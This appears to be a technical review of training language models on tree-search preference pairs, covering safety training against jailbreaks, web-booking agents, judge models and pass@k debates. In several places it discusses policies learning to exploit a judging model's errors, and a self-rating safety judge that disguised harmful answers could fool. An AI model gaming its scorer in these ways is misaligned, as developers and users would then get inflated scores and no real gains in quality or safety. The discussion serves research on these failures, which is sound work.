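For problems with checkable answers, the field has largely moved towards reinforcement learning. DeepSeek abandoned its attempt at MCTS and trained R1 with rewards for final answers. The group behind rStar-Math seems to have made a similar change. The recipe in *rStar2-Agent* (2025) starts with instruction-following training and continues with several stages of reinforcement learning. Its main algorithm is GRPO-RoC (Group Relative Policy Optimization with Resampling on Correct), a version of GRPO. Tree search is not among the recipe's main components.

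Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the current policy, so the training data reflect that policy's mistakes. It can use the size of an advantage as well as its sign, and it can do so without a tree. Where a program can check the answers and the developer has enough compute to sample repeatedly, offline pairs are hard to justify as the main training method.

However, the evidence for this is mostly indirect. None of the tree experiments above compares DPO on sibling pairs with training on advantages from the same trees, using the same model and equal compute. Adding trees to reinforcement learning has produced modest gains of about 1 to 3 points, but these gains don't show that reinforcement learning is the best use of a tree.

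Training on preference pairs is simpler than reinforcement learning. Once the dataset exists, DPO doesn't need new answers, a program to check them, or further search. A developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. Reinforcement learning has to alternate between generating answers and updating the model, which takes more software and coordination between processors.

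A dataset of pairs is also easier to reuse. Reinforcement learning data go out of date because the usual loss limits how far a token's probability can move from its value at sampling time. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, the loss stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has gone from 0.30 to 0.40, a ratio of 1.33. Training on pairs has no such cutoff. People can also inspect the pairs, remove bad ones and train several models on the rest, or use them to train a reward model, as in rStar-Math.

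Xie and colleagues found that old preference pairs train a model less well than new ones, which makes reusing them less effective. Reuse also isn't unique to pairs, since DeepSearch stores its correct solutions.

Preference pairs have their clearest advantage when the only available judgment is a comparison. A reader may be able to tell which of two explanations is clearer but not give either a meaningful score. DPO can train on that comparison directly. GRPO needs a score for every answer, so the developer would first have to convert the comparisons into scores, for example by training a reward model. The policy could then learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

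## Does the method work where there is no answer key?

Preference training began with qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but most of the evidence on tree search comes from mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. When someone wants advice, comfort or a description of a photograph, a model usually has to supply the scores.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* reports marginal gains from search on open-ended text. That is a reason for caution, but the survey includes no experiments of its own, and the gains are from search at answer time. Search that barely improves a single answer could still produce useful training data, because training averages over thousands of comparisons.

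### Safety training with two scores

Safety training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in the first few words of its reply. Such a model can fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or push the model into starting to comply. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to reason about the risks of a request before answering it. GPT-4o first wrote step-by-step answers to nearly 20,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on these answers. They then ran MCTS with the fine-tuned model, using 200 trials per prompt and four candidates at each node.

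The policy rated every finished answer itself, giving a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and a verdict of safe or unsafe. A program scaled both ratings to between −1 and 1 and combined them:

$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S\,(H + 2)$$

Here $S$ is the safety score and $H$ the helpfulness score. Since $H + 2$ always lies between 1 and 3, the safety verdict alone decides whether the reward is positive:

| Finished answer | $S$ | $H$ | Reward |
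|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and very helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but unhelpful, such as a bare refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe but vague | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

For an ordinary request, where nearly every answer is safe, the search looks for the most helpful one. For a harmful request, more detail makes an unsafe answer score worse. Zhang and colleagues derived the formula from three requirements:

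- A safe answer always beats an unsafe one.
- Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one.
- If one score stays at a suitable constant, differences in reward equal differences in the other score, so the search behaves like an ordinary one with a single aim.

The first requirement holds for finished answers but not for steps, because a step's value is an average. Suppose one step always leads to a bare refusal, with a reward of 1. Its sibling leads to a safe and very helpful answer 80 percent of the time and to a detailed unsafe one 20 percent of the time. The sibling's average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3, or 1.8, so it becomes the chosen step. With these rewards, a step could lead to unsafe answers almost a third of the time and still be chosen over the refusal.

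Two siblings formed a pair if their values were far enough apart and the higher value exceeded a threshold. The researchers trained on the pairs with DPO and repeated the search for three rounds. Each round used 10,000 safety and helpfulness prompts, and the last two rounds added some jailbreaks. In the results below, StrongReject measures safety under two jailbreak methods on a scale from 0 to 1. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of ordinary requests on which a judging model preferred the tested model's answer to GPT-4's.

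| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen-2-7B, StrongReject | Qwen-2-7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 25.6 | 0.38 | 20.1 |
| DPO on an existing dataset | 0.51 | 15.3 | 0.50 | 11.5 |
| DPO on the model's own self-rated answers, without reasoning | 0.46 | 26.4 | 0.51 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning on step-by-step answers | 0.65 | 31.2 | 0.74 | 20.3 |
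| The same, plus one round of tree pairs | 0.70 | 34.5 | 0.76 | 23.3 |
| The same, plus three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7 | 0.85 | 26.3 |

Ordinary DPO made both models safer but much less helpful, while the full method made them safer and more helpful. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's step-by-step answers, before any tree search, produced about half of the full method's safety gain in Llama and three quarters in Qwen.

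One experiment with Llama tests step-level pairs more directly. After the first round, the researchers trained a second model on pairs of whole answers from the same trees, using the same number of training samples. It scored 0.67 on StrongReject and 32.9 on AlpacaEval, while the model trained on step-level pairs scored 0.03 and 1.6 points higher. Repeating the search with the improved model mattered more for safety. When the researchers used all the prompts in a single round, the model scored 0.73 on StrongReject, compared with 0.88 after three rounds. They did not test pairs of independently sampled answers in the same reasoning format, so the contribution of the search itself is unknown.

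However, Qwen's score on a privacy benchmark fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the third round. The researchers tested refusals on only the harmful part of XsTest, a benchmark that also contains harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Their results therefore don't directly show whether the models began refusing harmless requests.

### Web tasks with a result only at the end

A restaurant booking either goes through or fails, but nothing on the website shows whether an early click was a good one. In 2024, Putta and colleagues therefore had the base model rank the candidate actions on each page. They prompted the model for the best action, removed it from the list and repeated this until every action was ranked. The ranking guided the search and counted towards the Q values used to select preference pairs.

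They trained Llama-3 70B to book tables on the live OpenTable website. The models trained with DPO all started from the fine-tuned version in the second row:

| Training | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| DPO on tree pairs, scored by outcome only | 75.2% |
| DPO on tree pairs, scored by outcome and ranking | 81.7% |
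| The same model, with MCTS at answer time | 95.4% |

Adding the ranking improved the result by 6.5 points over using outcomes alone. This suggests that a model's rankings of single steps can improve tree labels even when the model was not specially trained as a judge. But the evidence comes from one website. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the full method beat DPO on whole attempts by only 0.9 points. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to WebShop's shorter tasks, which took 6.8 steps on average, compared with 13.9 on the other site. With fewer steps, the model could learn from the outcomes which actions mattered.

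A model, GPT-4V, also decided whether each booking had succeeded. It reviewed the history of actions and the final screenshot, then checked the date and time, the party size, the customer's details and the final click. The researchers had tried Llama 70B, but human checks showed that a model with vision classified the results more accurately. They don't report how often GPT-4V was wrong. If it also scored the final tests, as seems likely, a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4V's mistakes could get a higher score.

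Searching on a live website is also difficult because the program has to go back and try different actions, but it can't take back an email or always reverse a payment. Putta and colleagues warn that this limits where their method is safe to use, and suggest adding separate safety checks and human supervision.

Later work on agents still uses tree search but trains on the results differently. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares winning and losing continuations from the same node and relates this form of reinforcement learning to step-level DPO. Its tests include questions that require combining several facts, and these have an answer key. *DEPO* (2025) uses MCTS to generate whole attempts and labels each one desirable or undesirable, without pairing them. It discards the worst attempts and has another model rewrite the agent's thoughts so that the desirable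 attempts use fewer tokens per step. Its labels therefore reflect the researchers' preference for brevity as well as success.

### Finding reasoning that fits an image

Models that reason about images sometimes mention objects that aren't there, first in their reasoning and then in the answer. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Matters* that DPO on whole responses mainly corrects the answer. Training on pairs with the same reasoning but different answers reduced hallucination about as much as training on pairs that differed in both.

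They therefore added a second loss, which keeps the answer $a$ fixed and changes the reasoning before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log g(a \mid c_w) - \log g(a \mid c_l)]\bigr)$$

Here $c_w$ is sound reasoning, $c_l$ is corrupted reasoning, and both follow the same image and question. Unlike a sibling pair, this comparison has two prefixes and one continuation. It trains the model to give the preferred answer more readily after sound reasoning than after corrupted reasoning. The loss has the same form as DPO, but it needs a separate justification because the $Z$ terms of two different prefixes don't cancel, so the usual derivation doesn't apply.

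MCTS produced only the chosen responses. The search ran up to 30 trials per question, and another model, Qwen3-VL, scored each finished response for logic, correctness and consistency with the image. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one. A program made the rejected response by taking an ordinary one and deleting the 20 percent of its words that the model's attention linked most closely to the image. This takes little compute, but text with missing words differs from a natural mistake, so the model might learn to recognise the gaps instead of unsupported claims.

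The researchers trained four models of about 7 billion parameters and had them describe 300 images. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one object that was not in the image. OPA-DPO is an earlier method that trains on whole responses.

| Model | Before training | OPA-DPO | With the second loss and MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
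| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

A list of the objects in each image served as the answer key, so these gains don't depend on a judging model's ratings. But on another benchmark, the share of real objects that the descriptions covered fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points for the three models reported, so the models may have avoided some errors by describing less. In the ablation, removing MCTS made hallucinations more common, but removing the second loss did more harm, so the new loss seems to matter more than the search.

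### Using trees to train the judges

If a model has to supply the scores, one way to improve the labels is to train a better judge. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, began by measuring how length affects existing judges. Each test compared a correct answer with an incorrect one of very different length. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer:

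| Judge | Correct answer is shorter | Correct answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 47.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% |

If the longer answer were correct half the time, GPT-4.1 would still choose it about 73 percent of the time. A policy trained on those labels would learn to write longer answers. Qwen3-VL-4B favored shorter answers. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

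To counter the bias, Chen, Yao and colleagues used MCTS to produce four kinds of answer: short and correct, short and wrong, long and correct, and long and wrong. In every pair the correct answer was the chosen one, whatever the lengths, so a judge couldn't learn the labels from length alone. Adding 13,000 of these pairs to 142,000 existing ones had the following effect on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Test | Before training | Existing pairs | With tree pairs added |
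|---|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark, overall | 50.8 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| Comparisons of different lengths | 24.7 | 26.2 | 34.2 |
| Flawed reasoning with a correct answer | 84.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| VL-RewardBench | 63.9 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 65.7 | 65.4 | 65.7 |

The second and third rows are parts of the researchers' own benchmark. The tree pairs helped where they resembled the test but made little difference on the two older benchmarks. Another version, trained with reinforcement learning, reached 62.4 overall. Half of its data came from trees, but the researchers didn't train a version the same way without tree data, so the search may not be the reason for that score.

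These pairs came from problems with known answers. The approach uses those answers to train a judge, which can then score tasks that have no answer key. But a judge that learns to score correct solutions above long ones won't necessarily get better at judging kindness or tact, and the experiments did not test those qualities.

### Is the survey right about open-ended tasks?

The survey's conclusion fits these results reasonably well once we separate the tree's effect from that of the rest of each method. In safety training, step-level pairs beat whole-answer pairs by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval. In long-form writing, Ping and colleagues found almost no benefit from tree pairs until they added critiques. The lead was larger for restaurant bookings, 3.4 points with outcome scores alone and 9.9 with the ranking, but a booking has a definite result, so it is closer to mathematics than to writing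 an essay. The tasks, models and baselines differ, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Zhang and colleagues also directly tested search at answer time. They trained a process reward model on their search trees and used it either to choose among whole answers or to guide a search over steps. Each method raised the StrongReject score by about 0.06 and the AlpacaEval score by just over 3 points. These modest gains show that search can improve open-ended answers when the scorer is good enough.

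### Whose preference does the label express?

When a person compares two answers, the label records that person's choice. In tree search, the policy writes the two steps being compared and their continuations, another model rates the results, and the developers decide what that model should look for and how to combine its ratings, so the label depends on all three. In *STAIR*, for instance, the researchers decided that safety comes before helpfulness. Human preferences can still enter indirectly, through the judging model's training data.

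Emotional support is the application furthest from having an answer key. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025), one model plays the person seeking help, another plays the supporter, a third ranks the possible strategies, and a fourth scores each reply for empathy, information, human-likeness and effectiveness. The preference pairs therefore depend on a simulated person's reactions and a model's scores, and don't show whether a real person would feel better. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) also expands dialogues with MCTS, starting from 1,500 existing conversations. It separates training from test conversations before the search begins, which prevents leakage but doesn't show whether the scores match what people want.

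A single judge can also hide disagreement among people. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B and many people label the pair, their split limits how far DPO separates the two answers, much as smoothing by visit counts does. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 58 times what it was under the reference model. A judging model that always chooses A removes this limit because its labels show no disagreement. Sampling the judge's verdict several times would help only if the judge's uncertainty matched the disagreement among people.

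As with any learned scorer, the search also steers towards answers that the judge overrates. In *STAIR*, the policy judges its own safety. If it fails to recognise a detailed harmful answer as unsafe, $S$ becomes 1 instead of −1, and the reward changes from −3, the lowest possible, to 3, the highest. The improved jailbreak scores suggest that such errors did not dominate training, but the most convincing disguises are the most likely to cause them.

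The four main studies differ in how far people or answer keys checked the scores:

| Work | Source of the scores | Check against people or known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The policy's own ratings of safety and helpfulness | None reported for the ratings |
| Putta and colleagues | GPT-4V for bookings, the base model for single actions | Human checks helped select GPT-4V |
| Kong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | Lists of objects in the test images, but no reported check of the training scores |
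| Chen, Yao and colleagues | Correctness of the final answer, with a judging model to guide the search | Known answers to the problems |

Tests of the trained models often used language models as judges too. GPT-4o graded the StrongReject answers, for example, and GPT-4 decided whether the trained models had refused other harmful requests. If these judges share a bias with the model that labelled the pairs, training can raise the scores without making the answers better for people.

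People could check the labels directly, with a modest amount of work, by picking the better option in each of a random sample of pairs without seeing the labels. With 400 pairs, their measured rate of agreement with the labels would usually fall within about 5 percentage points of the true rate. None of the four studies reports such a check. It would be most useful for pairs of unfinished steps, where people may find it hard to say which is better.

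## Do the gains last, and do they carry over to other tasks and models?

A higher test score after training on preference pairs from tree search can overstate the model's gains in four ways. The model may still need the search to reach the better answers. It may have improved only on the kind of question it trained on. The pairs may not help any other model. Further rounds of search and training may add nothing or undo earlier gains.

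### From the search to the unaided model

Xie and colleagues measured how often a search found a correct answer and how often the model's single most probable answer was correct, before and after training:

| | ARC-C | AI2 Science, middle school | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, before | 60.6 | 70.9 | 75.9 |
| Search, before | 83.0 | 90.5 | 85.8 |
| Single answer, after | 76.4 | 88.2 | 80.7 |
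| Search, after | 92.1 | 97.3 | 90.2 |

Training closed 71 percent of the original gap between search and single answers on ARC-C, 88 percent on AI2 Science and 48 percent on GSM8K. Training could not be expected to close the gap completely, because the answer key guided the search. On multiple-choice questions, a search that makes several attempts with the key will also find the right option by luck.

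Search also improved, and after training it still beat the model's single answer by 9 to 16 points, so it could still supply preference data for another round. In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, by contrast, search stopped helping after two rounds.

### The two theorems and their conditions

Xie and colleagues prove that training on a fixed dataset can fail and that training on fresh data converges, but both proofs assume a single prompt with one best answer and $n$ worse ones. In each of $M$ rounds, a program draws two different answers from a sampling policy and labels them, and the best answer wins every comparison it appears in.

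The first theorem assumes a fixed sampling policy that gives some wrong answer a probability of at most $\epsilon$, while the model in training gives that answer a probability of at least $c$ at some point. Then, with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon M$ over $M$ rounds, there are weights that bring the loss to zero on every pair but give the best answer a probability of at most $1 - c$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, $c = 0.4$ and 100 rounds, this failure is possible with a probability of at least 80 percent. At 500 rounds the bound is zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

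The theorem proves that bad weights exist, but training may not find them. A network uses the same weights for all its answers, so making one wrong answer less likely often also makes similar ones less likely, including some that never appeared in a pair.

In the second theorem, every pair comes from the latest policy, and each round keeps the loss at zero on all pairs so far. Each round then permanently eliminates one wrong answer, until only the best one is left. The proof doesn't involve a tree, and pairs of whole answers sampled from the current policy also satisfy its conditions, so the theorem supports using fresh data, not MCTS in particular.

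Zero loss is the less troubling idealization. Xie and colleagues also show that if the ordinary DPO loss on a pair is at most $\ell$, then

$$\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \le (e^{\ell} - 1)^{1/\beta}\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and two answers were equally likely at the start, a loss of 0.5 means the rejected answer's probability is at most 1.3 percent, and a loss of 0.1 means it is below one in a billion.

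The theorem's assumption of a finite list of answers is a bigger problem, because training that eliminated a real model's wrong solutions one per round would never finish. Real training works because the model generalises from one wrong answer to others, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

Perfect labels matter even more, because a single reversed label would permanently eliminate the best answer. Without ground-truth solutions, 81.2 percent of the training signals in these experiments were accurate. At that accuracy, five comparisons involving the best answer would all be labelled correctly only 35 percent of the time. Although the theorem supports driving the loss as low as possible in each round, noisy labels are a reason to stop earlier.

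### Old pairs against new ones

The measured benefit of new tree pairs depends on the task. Compared with tree pairs from the original model, they added less than one point on GSM8K and MATH, but about six on ARC-C, AI2 Science and CSQA. This fits the first theorem. The starting model had already trained on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems, including those used to generate the pairs, so its original samples probably stayed representative for longer. It started out weaker on science and common-sense questions and had more to change.

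The version with new pairs also used more of the training data on the science and common-sense questions, 48 percent compared with 19 percent for the version with old pairs, so some of its advantage may come from the longer run.

As the model trained on new preference pairs, its accuracy on ARC-C peaked, dipped and recovered in cycles. Xie and colleagues attribute this to too little optimization in each round, but they don't test the explanation by varying the number of passes per round. Conflicting labels in successive batches could produce similar swings. Whatever the cause, the score depends on when training stops, and using the test questions to choose the stopping point would inflate it.

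Their plots of training compute use a cumulative pass rate, which counts a question as solved if any saved version of the model so far has solved it. This rate can't fall, so the plots don't show whether later versions fail questions that earlier versions solved.

### Questions the model did not train on

Xie and colleagues kept one dataset, SciQ, out of preference training, and accuracy on it still rose from 80.8 to 88.5 percent. Training on old tree pairs gave 87.4 percent and training on whole-answer pairs gave 87.6, so most of the rise didn't require new tree pairs. Fine-tuning the model to answer directly gave 86.4 percent. Like several of the training sets, SciQ consists of multiple-choice science questions, so the result shows transfer to new questions more than to a new kind of task.

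Training also lengthened the model's reasoning, which sometimes made its answers worse. One question was what increases in the atmosphere when people cut down a rain forest. Before preference training, the model answered "carbon" straight away. Afterwards, it correctly explained that felled trees release carbon dioxide, but then argued that the extra carbon would make more plants grow and concluded that oxygen would increase.

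### Searching over plans in order to generalise

*CPL* (critical plan step learning) tests transfer more broadly. It searches over plans and writes out the solution only in the last step. The researchers started from DeepSeekMath-Base-7B and used 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, without the human-written solutions. They ran 200 trials per question on 5,000 questions in the first round and 100 per question on all 15,000 in the second. They paired each plan step that had a positive value with every sibling that had a negative value, but kept only one pair per node for the written solutions.

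Their loss, Step-APO, subtracts the difference in value between the two steps inside the DPO formula, much like the loss of Liao and colleagues. The first two columns below cover the training tasks. HumanEval tests programming, BBH tests difficult reasoning, and MMLU-STEM tests science and mathematics.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | ARC-C | GPQA | BBH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
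| Original model | 35.2 | 63.2 | 40.9 | 52.1 | 25.8 | 58.8 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 36.3 | 63.8 | 42.7 | 54.4 | 28.8 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| The same, plus DPO on whole answers | 37.7 | 69.3 | 43.9 | 54.6 | 24.2 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| The same, plus DPO on single steps | 37.9 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 | 59.4 | 54.7 |
| The same, plus Step-APO | 40.6 | 71.1 | 48.8 | 55.6 | 31.3 | 60.2 | 55.2 |
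| Step-APO, second round | 41.6 | 73.8 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 34.3 | 60.5 | 54.9 |

Ordinary DPO on single steps raised the GSM8K score by 6 points over fine-tuning but lowered the average of the other five tests by 0.7. Step-APO raised that average by 2.2 points with data from the same search. Plan-level pairs alone were therefore not enough to carry the gains over to other tests, and the size of the value gaps seems to have mattered too.

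The finished model beat the original by an average of 5.7 points on the five unfamiliar tests, but the largest gains were on the smallest tests. HumanEval has 164 problems, the GPQA set has 198, and BBH has 6,511. Weighting each test by its number of questions reduces the average gain to 2.4 points. With 198 questions and scores near 30 percent, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 4.5 points, so the drop in the GPQA score under ordinary DPO could be due to chance.

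There is little direct evidence that training on plans works better than training on solutions. The original model scored 58.8 on BBH, compared with 58.9 after fine-tuning on ordinary solutions and 59.5 after fine-tuning on plans. The researchers also found that adding more plan pairs helped on MATH, BBH and GPQA, while adding more solution pairs hurt. But they didn't run the same search over solution steps with the same loss, so we can't tell from these results how much of the transfer came from planning.

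### One model's tree, another model's training

Xie and colleagues repeated their method on Llama2-13B, and its scores rose by 4.4 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH. The larger model was trained on preference pairs from its own search trees, so the experiment shows that the method works on another model but doesn't test whether one model's pairs can improve another.

*FastMCTS* comes closer, since a 72-billion-parameter model generated the preference pairs used to train a 7-billion-parameter student. The researchers tested only one student, from the same model family as the teacher, and did not compare these pairs with pairs from the student's own search trees.

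Preference data will probably be less useful for training a different model, because Q values depend on the model that wrote the rollouts. A 72-billion-parameter model may finish a difficult argument that a 7-billion-parameter model can't, so a step that leads into that argument can earn a high Q value from the larger model and still be a bad choice for the smaller one.

A stronger teacher also provides text that the student would rarely generate. The benefit of this text can outweigh the mismatch in the labels, but it comes from the teacher's knowledge, and teacher samples drawn without tree search might provide it too.

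### Shrinking variety over repeated rounds

Search works by choosing among different candidate answers, but training on its results tends to make a model's answers less varied. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, measured this loss over nine rounds of self-training on MATH. In each round, Mistral-7B wrote 32 answers per question and then trained on the correct ones. Accuracy rose more and more slowly, while the share of distinct equations among the correct answers fell sharply. The chance of finding several different correct answers among the samples rose at first and then declined.

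Earlier self-training methods typically stopped improving after three to five rounds. Zeng and colleagues found that selecting answers with a process reward model as well as the answer key kept the answers more varied. Their full method also adjusts the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are) and the selection threshold each round. With these adjustments, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 kept rising.

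They trained on correct answers rather than preference pairs. DPO could reduce variety faster because it also makes the rejected text less likely, and that text may contain a valid approach that the model failed to finish.

### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, to measure the range of problems a model can solve. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

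In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with an answer key. The trained models did better with few samples per problem, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell.

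Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They conclude that this training makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. By contrast, training on long solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k above the original model's at every $k$ they plotted.

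Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the decline occurs but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100 percent. More training on it can't expand the range of problems the model can solve, but it can still make the model lose others. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

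They also tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of others that it had solved before. Some of the newly solved problems are due to chance. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77 percent probability of failing 256 times in a row, and it may succeed in the next 256 attempts without having learned anything. Stronger evidence of learning comes from a version trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

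Their final method matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Three of the differences were 0.4 points or less. The fourth was 10 points on AIME 2025, or three of its 30 problems.

The dispute continued through 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond its starting range. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the final output distribution but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that a model is most at risk of losing the problems it solves only occasionally, which are also those where search at answer time helps most. It recommends reporting which problems the original model solved and the trained one lost, because a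 rise in pass@1 can hide these losses.

Branching alone doesn't prevent the loss. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* compared several methods on five mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average pass@k (k was 8 on one benchmark and 64 on the others) was 51.2 before training, 58.3 after GRPO and 56.7 after TreeRL, the tree method of Hou and colleagues. The paper's own method, which searches hard problems more and rewards differences between sibling branches, reached 60.4. It also found that extra samples on easy training problems lowered pass@256, while extra samples on hard ones raised it.

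### What the debate implies for search-made pairs

The reasoning in these experiments about which problems to train on also applies to DPO, though the numbers don't apply directly because the experiments used reinforcement learning. A preference pair usually needs both a success and a failure, and problems that provide both within a few attempts are mostly ones whose pass@256 is already close to 100 percent. Recipes that take chosen steps only from correct paths also discard every unsolved problem. Training on such pairs can make a model more reliable, but it can do little to expand the set of problems the model can solve.

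Tree search could do more on problems that plain sampling almost never solves. Suppose a solution needs four good steps, and the policy writes each with probability 0.05. A complete solution appears about once in 160,000 attempts, so pass@256 is 0.16 percent. A search with a perfect scorer would need about 20 candidates per step, or 80 in total. If training on the resulting pairs raised each step's probability to 0.5, the model would solve the problem in 6 percent of single attempts and almost certainly at least once in 256.

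By the pass@256 measure, the model would have gained an ability, although it could already write every one of the steps. The gain depends on a scorer that recognises a good first step long before the answer appears, which is what scorers do least reliably on hard problems.

### An experiment that would test all four kinds of transfer

A decisive test would use three models: two of about 8 billion parameters from different families, and a larger recent reasoning model. Each would produce four datasets from the same prompts, with the same answer key:

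| Dataset | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Sibling pairs from MCTS | The full method |
| Sibling pairs from random cuts in sampled answers | Shared prefixes without search |
| Pairs of independently sampled answers | Preference training without shared prefixes |
| The chosen MCTS answers alone, for fine-tuning | The benefit of good text without comparisons |

Every model would train on its own data and on the other two models' data. With three random seeds, this comes to 108 training runs. A further control would keep one model's pairs but relabel the steps using another model's rollouts. If the relabelled pairs trained that second model better, it would mean that the labels fail to transfer, rather than the text.

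The experiment would have to run twice, once with equal numbers of pairs and similar quality gaps, and once with equal total compute, counting what evaluators use and what goes into trees that produce no pairs. To test later rounds, each model would also train for six rounds on fresh data it generates itself, and be compared with a control trained on the same number of pairs from the original model.

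The measures should include pass@1, pass@256, answer length, the number of different correct approaches, and which problems the model newly solves or no longer solves after training. A second set of samples from the untrained model would show how many of these gains and losses to expect by chance. The tests should cover new mathematics problems, programming, science, and writing tasks that people judge without knowing which model wrote what. In areas with answer keys, about 5,000 questions each would reduce the standard error of a difference in scores to one point. That is enough to detect a lead of two or three points, but not the half-point leads common in the published comparisons.
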